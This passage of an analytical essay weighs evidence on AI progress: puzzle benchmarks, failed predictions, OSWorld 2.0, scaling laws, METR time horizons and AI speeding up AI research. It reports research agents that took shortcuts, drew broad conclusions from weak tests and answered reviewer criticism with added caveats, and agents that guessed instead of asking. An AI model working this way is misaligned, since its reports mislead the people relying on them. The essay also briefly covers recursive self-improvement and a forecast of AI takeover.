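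In his last experiment, Lawsen had several models write a short program to print the 32,767 moves that solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of listing them. Nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models clearly had a correct method available. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare using one to a student handing in an answer from software in an integration exam. That objection is fair if the aim is to test unaided reasoning, but it has less force if the question is whether a system built on LLMs can get the work done.

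A retest distinguished between some of these explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still struggled at around 8 disks, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. Two models taking turns began to struggle at 4 disks, and mostly moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or reaching the goal.

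On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat could hold four people. This version is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back without separating an actor from their agent. The hardest cases were 4 and 5 pairs with a boat for three. Gemini also had little difficulty with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. Since Gemini is from the same year as those models, their failure probably does not reflect a fundamental limit.

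So the paper provides only weak evidence of a limit. Shojaee and colleagues didn't derive the point of collapse from a theory, and they had already seen the results when they suggested that River Crossing was harder because it is rarer on the web. The failure at 8 disks persisted after one change of model and one change of method, but the system with a better harness, which took a vote on every move, solved 20 disks without an error. Nobody asked people, for comparison, to write out 255 moves without touching a disk or correcting a mistake. The experiments do show that reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures by themselves, which matters for any job that consists of such procedures and has no program to do them.

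### Predicted limits that fell

In January 2022, LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought even a vastly larger language model could never learn from text. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun said that this is obvious to people but that no text explains it. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

The mistake was to assume that a model can learn a fact only if a text states it. In stories about trays, carts and trains, the cups and passengers move with whatever carries them, and a model can learn this pattern by learning to predict such stories well. LeCun's example became well known, so later models may also have been trained on text that gives the answer. A better test would use objects and surfaces that nobody had discussed.

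Several later predictions did no better. LeCun's formula for compounding errors implied that long answers were almost certain to fail, but a system built from LLMs made more than a million correct moves in a row. ARC Prize expected models to need more exploration than people in unfamiliar games, but Astra needed less. McCoy and colleagues made a more cautious prediction, that models would find unlikely answers harder than likely ones, and this was still true of o1 even though it scored much higher than earlier models.

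According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun argued more generally in May 2026 that real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, and that LLMs therefore aren't intelligent. This is harder to refute than the claim about the table, because when a model solves a problem, critics can always suspect that it trained on something similar. Outsiders can't rule that out for Astra's games.

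### Open-ended research

One failure that remained in 2026 was in AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model plus additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

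They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to its computing setup and hundreds of experiments. But it gave up its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and drew broad conclusions from negative results. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

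The agent also responded badly to criticism. It could send its drafts to AI reviewers. Its own reviewer, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, didn't recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing the research.

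Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators, who study these systems for a living, what would happen. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The failure recurred when the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. That makes it less likely that a single model or its software caused the failure, but two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the original authors had spent months on their questions. More time might not have helped the agents much, though, since both finished with hours left and more than half their model budget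 unspent.

This gap may not persist as models improve. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their scores as rewards in RL. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything. The finding applies only to the models Kirgis and colleagues have tested so far, and they plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Long tasks on a computer

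XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides a larger sample from office work, with 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the instructions, finding the right amounts in a pile of receipts, matching them to bank charges, and looking up employee details in an old report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence is inconsistent.

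At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, although its average partial score was 54.8%. A task counts as complete only if the model passes every checkpoint, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. None of the models the researchers plotted completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes.

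The agents could mostly click, type and write code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of their activity. Two annotators completed each task while the researchers were building the benchmark, and the researchers removed tasks that stayed unclear or impossible. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often an office worker would complete one without a mistake.

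Better software around a model helps it complete more tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, each played by the same model. A manager keeps a record of what is done and chooses the next step, an executor carries out that step without seeing the earlier history, and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it. Only facts that the auditor has confirmed enter the record. With this software, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of the tasks instead of 2.8%. On about a third of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3%.

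The comparison for Qwen isn't exact, because the new harness could also assign steps to an executor that used typed commands instead of the screen. Still, a large part of the failure seems to come from losing track, which software can reduce. Most tasks remained unfinished even with the new harness.

Newer systems have also raised the scores. A leaderboard by Steel.dev lists developer-reported full completion rates of 28.25% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable run used modified tasks and grading, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise from 20.6% is real progress. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are partial scores. The failure persisted but had weakened within a few months of the benchmark's launch, as we would expect of a weakness that developers are working on rather than a fixed limit.

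### Household robots

Housework is the standard example of a physical job that is easy for people and hard for machines. It also fits LeCun's theory better than the pushed table does, because a robot has to grip a wet glass, not just describe what would happen to it. The video-trained model V-JEPA 2 succeeded in at most 80% of its attempts to move an object. At that rate, a robot that couldn't recover from a failure would clear all ten objects from a table about 11% of the time.

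Those results come from one research system and don't show what later robots can do. A robot's failure is also hard to trace to its training, because the robot may have poor hands, slow motors or no sense of touch. Robots can learn from video and their own movements as well as from text. If they still fail at housework after long training on video and movement, that would be evidence against present methods of learning physical skills, but not specifically against next-token prediction.

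### What overturned predictions prove

The failed predictions don't show that the remaining ones will fail too, because models overcome the easy limits first, so the limits that remain aren't a fair sample. Suppose critics name 20 limits, of which 5 are permanent and 15 are temporary, and models overcome half of the remaining temporary ones each year. After three years, models have overcome about 13 limits, so nearly two thirds of the predictions were wrong. But 5 of the roughly 7 limits left are permanent.

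The numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real share or has a complete list of predictions. People remember the claim about the table because it was so confident and failed so quickly, while cautious predictions that came true attract little attention. Counting the famous mistakes therefore exaggerates how often critics are wrong.

The failures are more informative about particular lines of reasoning. The pushed-table example counts against any argument that a model can't learn something merely because no text states it. It has little bearing on Byrnes's argument, which concerns what fixed weights can do with new material, or on judgement in research. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He still thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and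 produce real breakthroughs. These views are compatible, because models may have passed many tests that once seemed decisive and still fail others.

Repeated mistakes should also make critics less confident about what is impossible. Anyone can test the claim that current models can't do something, but the claim that no model trained on text will ever do it needs an argument that rules out every indirect way of learning it. LeCun's argument about the table did not rule them all out.

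### When a job needs every step

An average score can make a system look closer to doing a job than it is. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit on average but completed only one task in five. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned about 43% of the credit on average. Its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, because a task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8% would complete a 27-checkpoint task about once in 11 million attempts.

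An agent with independent errors would need to pass each checkpoint 97.5% of the time to finish half of all 27-checkpoint tasks. Small improvements in reliability can therefore matter more than large improvements in what the agent does best. Small improvements in reliability can also be expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks at a cost of about $72 per task, while Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% at about $34 per task.

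Unevenness matters most when one ability is missing. Suppose an accountant's job has ten necessary parts, and a system does nine perfectly but can't do the tenth. It averages 90% but can't do the job alone. If the tenth part is asking a client about a missing invoice, a person can do that in a few minutes, and the system may still save nearly all of the accountant's time. But if most jobs had a gap like this, the system would not be AGI by OpenAI's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

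Handing the last part to a person works only if someone knows which part that is. An agent that stops and asks for the invoice is easy to help, but if it guesses the amount and submits the accounts, the accountant has to check all ten parts, which may take longer than doing the work herself. Kirgis and colleagues met the same problem with the research papers. The agents had produced them in six days without help on the engineering, but it took experts who already knew the subject to establish how little the agents had found, and such careful reviews take days.

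## Whether progress is steady, and how it could speed up or stall

The shape of progress depends on the measure used. Two long series of measurements cover most of the history of modern LLMs and describe much the same progress, but one is close to a straight line and the other is exponential.

### A straight line and an exponential

The straight line is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty D and each model a capability C, and assumes that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

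score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, a model 10 points below the difficulty scores 12%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%. Easy benchmarks rank the early models and hard ones rank the later models, with enough overlap to put them all on one scale.

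Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The rise was steady, at about 15 points a year both in the eleven months to GPT-5 in August 2025 (13.4 points) and in the ten months from then to Claude Fable 5 (12.5 points). Individual scores are less exact, and the 90% interval for Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, is equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate.

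The time horizon, a metric introduced in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has grown exponentially. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the metric the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the horizon at 80% success grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Later measurements put the doubling time at about four months.

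Naam also gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. A steady 14-point gain on one chart is therefore consistent with a roughly sevenfold increase in task length on the other.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no chart of AI has a good vertical axis. Nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same gain in capability, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. We can usually use test scores to find which of two models is better, but not how much better, so we can't determine from scores alone whether progress is exponential or slowing down.

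Comparisons over time on one scale are still informative, especially if several scales agree. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024. Rescaling either measure could remove its acceleration, but it would be odd for two different measures to need the same correction at about the same time. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and its analysis of the acceleration may not hold outside programming and mathematics.

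The bend coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The best of them scored 132.7 in September 2024. At that rate, the top score would have reached about 143 by June 2026, but the actual record was 162.5. The lower figure isn't a fair estimate of what pretraining alone could have achieved, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning. But the steady progress since 2024 came from a different method than the progress before it, so the whole series can't show that one method was enough. At most, it supports the weaker claim that developers found a new method before the old one stopped producing gains.

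### How far the measurements reach

The time horizon is becoming harder to measure as models improve. METR's January 2026 suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026). If a model completes nearly every task in a suite, its score depends on a few failures.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double the horizons without changing the doubling time.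 The doubling time would be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

In November 2026, METR updated its time horizon measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

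Naam's main complaint is that agents' time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than on real work. He estimates, from figures Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers' tasks, that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap was expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster.

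A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark figure in about twenty months. The gap alone would then only be a delay. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, at least when measured at 80% success between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that estimated success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. By that comparison, the horizon at a success rate of about 25% at least doubled in seven months. That is still slower than doubling every four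 months, and a 35% success rate is of limited use to anyone who has to check the work.

The results also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Benchmark scores also vary by subject, which a single index can hide. Lee splits the ECI by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model. A steady rise in the index is therefore weak evidence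 that the abilities an employer needs are improving as steadily.

### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

A steady improvement in single steps can produce a sudden improvement in whole tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and errors are independent:

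| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A seemingly small improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% per step, turns a system that almost never finishes the task into one that usually does. If the error rate per step halves every four months, this improvement takes about 13 months. Under the same assumption of a constant risk of error, halving the error rate also doubles the time horizon. The same improvement can therefore appear as a steady exponential on METR's chart and as a sudden change in one particular job.

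Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many apparent jumps in ability. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, small models scored close to zero, but accuracy rose steeply beyond a certain size. If abilities really arise like this, a developer can't know what the next model will be able to do, and an ability that AGI needs might appear with little warning.

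Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. With partial credit for each digit, the improvement is gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the right choice from a list. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a similarly strict scoring rule.

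The reply is convincing about how models improve, but the jumps are still important. A customer who needs a five-digit sum doesn't benefit from getting four digits right. All-or-nothing scoring is often what matters in practice, and gradual scoring mainly helps people see the change coming. The squared scoring of ARC-AGI-3 may likewise have made recent gains on that test look more sudden, though the best model also completed far more levels.

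Later work suggests that some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The same pattern appeared with gradual measures. One possible reason is that some tasks need a method that is useless until the network has learned most of the method's parts.

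Researchers can sometimes predict such thresholds. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. This method is useful for anticipating what the next model can do, but of little use for predicting abilities several generations away.

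### What could slow progress down

Scaling laws have diminishing returns built into them. They often take the form

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants and L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part no predictor can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Only the second term, the reducible loss, can shrink.

With b = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. A hundred times as much computing power removes 21%, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported an exponent of about this size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, though their fit had no irreducible term. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) included an irreducible term in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language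 Models*, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 when model size and data grow together. Ten times the computing power would remove about 30% of the reducible loss at that rate. With either exponent, removing the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase in computing power.

An 11% fall in the reducible loss could take a model across a threshold for some valuable task, so small reductions in loss needn't mean small gains in ability. The main danger to steady progress is that it depends on exponential growth in inputs. If progress follows the logarithm of computing power, a company that goes from quadrupling its computing power each year to doubling it will get half as much progress per year from that source.

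Human text is also limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. This stock is about nine times what DeepSeek used for V4, enough to support roughly 80 times as much computing under the rule that data should grow with the square root of computing power. Developers can go further by reusing text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same data up to four times worked nearly as well as training on new data. Many developers also generate text with models, but that text has to contain something the next model doesn't already know.

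Reinforcement learning (RL) produced the faster growth since 2024 partly because developers had used very little of it before. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers can therefore get the quick gains from raising RL's share only once, and after that RL can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Each success also becomes more expensive as tasks get longer, because a long attempt still provides little feedback.

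Models' usefulness could also stall while their scores keep rising, if one ability that most jobs need improved much more slowly than the rest. METR's November results make judgement a plausible candidate, since no program can check whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is hard to measure.

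### AI that speeds up AI research

All these limits depend on people doing the research. If AI systems do more of it, they may find better methods before the old ones stop producing gains. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it. The company also said it had not yet seen a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

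The rise from 1% to 26% illustrates how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. If the share goes on rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead about half the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. If the odds instead go on multiplying by the same factor, the share will already be about 92% in February 2027. Two data points can't distinguish these curves. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading its research by mid-2027 and possibly near-full automation by the end of that year, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

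The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the conclusions quoted by thezvi, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of it. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping researchers rather than working alone.

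Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Epoch's public scores support both points. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, about 1.7 times as fast. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, whereas Fable 5 was slightly ahead of every OpenAI model at the time. The industry's record kept rising at its usual rate of about 15 points a year. METR also counted unreleased models, which outsiders can't check.

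Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out training compute but not every other input, such as staff or the computing used for experiments. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

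Employees report much larger effects. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. People can misjudge this badly. In an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and the 12-fold figure might still be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

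1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 55% of research work 12 times as fast (f = 0.55, s = 12), research as a whole goes 2.0 times as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including some of the judgement that METR found models were weak at.

Progress can slow even if each new generation of AI models speeds up research. Suppose the latest generation took a year, and each generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before because the easy improvements come first. If each new generation makes research 1.3 times as fast, the next three take 13.8, 16 and 18.4 months. If each makes research 1.8 times as fast, the next three take 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months, and any number of further generations would fit into the next five years. In reality, something else would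 limit the pace first, such as the time an experiment takes to run.

Cunningham and colleagues judge that this feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. METR later found that the pace had doubled, but this measures how much AI helps now, not whether each gain produces a larger one, so it doesn't refute their judgment. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

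Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI have reached, or may have reached, the companies' official risk thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and classed it as "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

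### Who expects which shape

People who expect fast progress mostly rely on this feedback. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry, and called on companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, agents were doing months-long software tasks by late 2026. Agents have not got nearly that far on real work. But METR's report led the group to revise its timelines. thezvi puts the chance that a superintelligent system will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and the AI Futures Project considers it more likely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

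Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also expects the present line of models to reach AGI. The existing trend might be enough, even without runaway feedback, if developers keep finding ways to use more computing power, as they did when they added RL to pretraining.

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because the easy gains from expanding RL will be over by then. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object to the method more than to its rate of improvement. LeCun wants systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, while Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

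Researchers are more cautious in surveys than the companies are. In a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That answer addresses the "same recipe" claim, and a researcher could give it and still expect AGI soon from a new idea. The respondents also answered before most of the gains from RL.

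In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so slow progress in one ability could delay the date by decades even if all the others improved quickly. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

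These groups disagree partly about things that nobody will be able to observe for years, but each view also makes earlier events more or less likely:

| View | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Amodei, the AI Futures Project: feedback speeds progress up | AI leads most research at a company, but its models improve no faster than in 2026 |
| Brockman: present methods reach AGI | Spending keeps growing while success on long, hard-to-check work stays flat |
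| Ord: slowing from 2027 | The ECI still gains 14 points a year or more after RL has become a large, stable share of training budgets |
| LeCun, Marcus: the design has to change | An LLM-based system handles new physical situations or learns a deep new field without the components they consider necessary |
| Most AAAI respondents: scaling isn't enough | Larger versions of existing systems close the gaps in judgement and lasting learning |
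| Forecasting Research Institute's median: around 2050 | Systems do several whole professions better than nearly all the people in them before 2030 |

Another year of steady ECI scores would count somewhat against Ord's view but hardly affect LeCun's and Marcus's. We would learn more if companies published success rates for the same mix of real work tasks every few months, along with the time people spent checking the results. OpenAI now releases part of this data. Most of the evidence about Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration, remains private.
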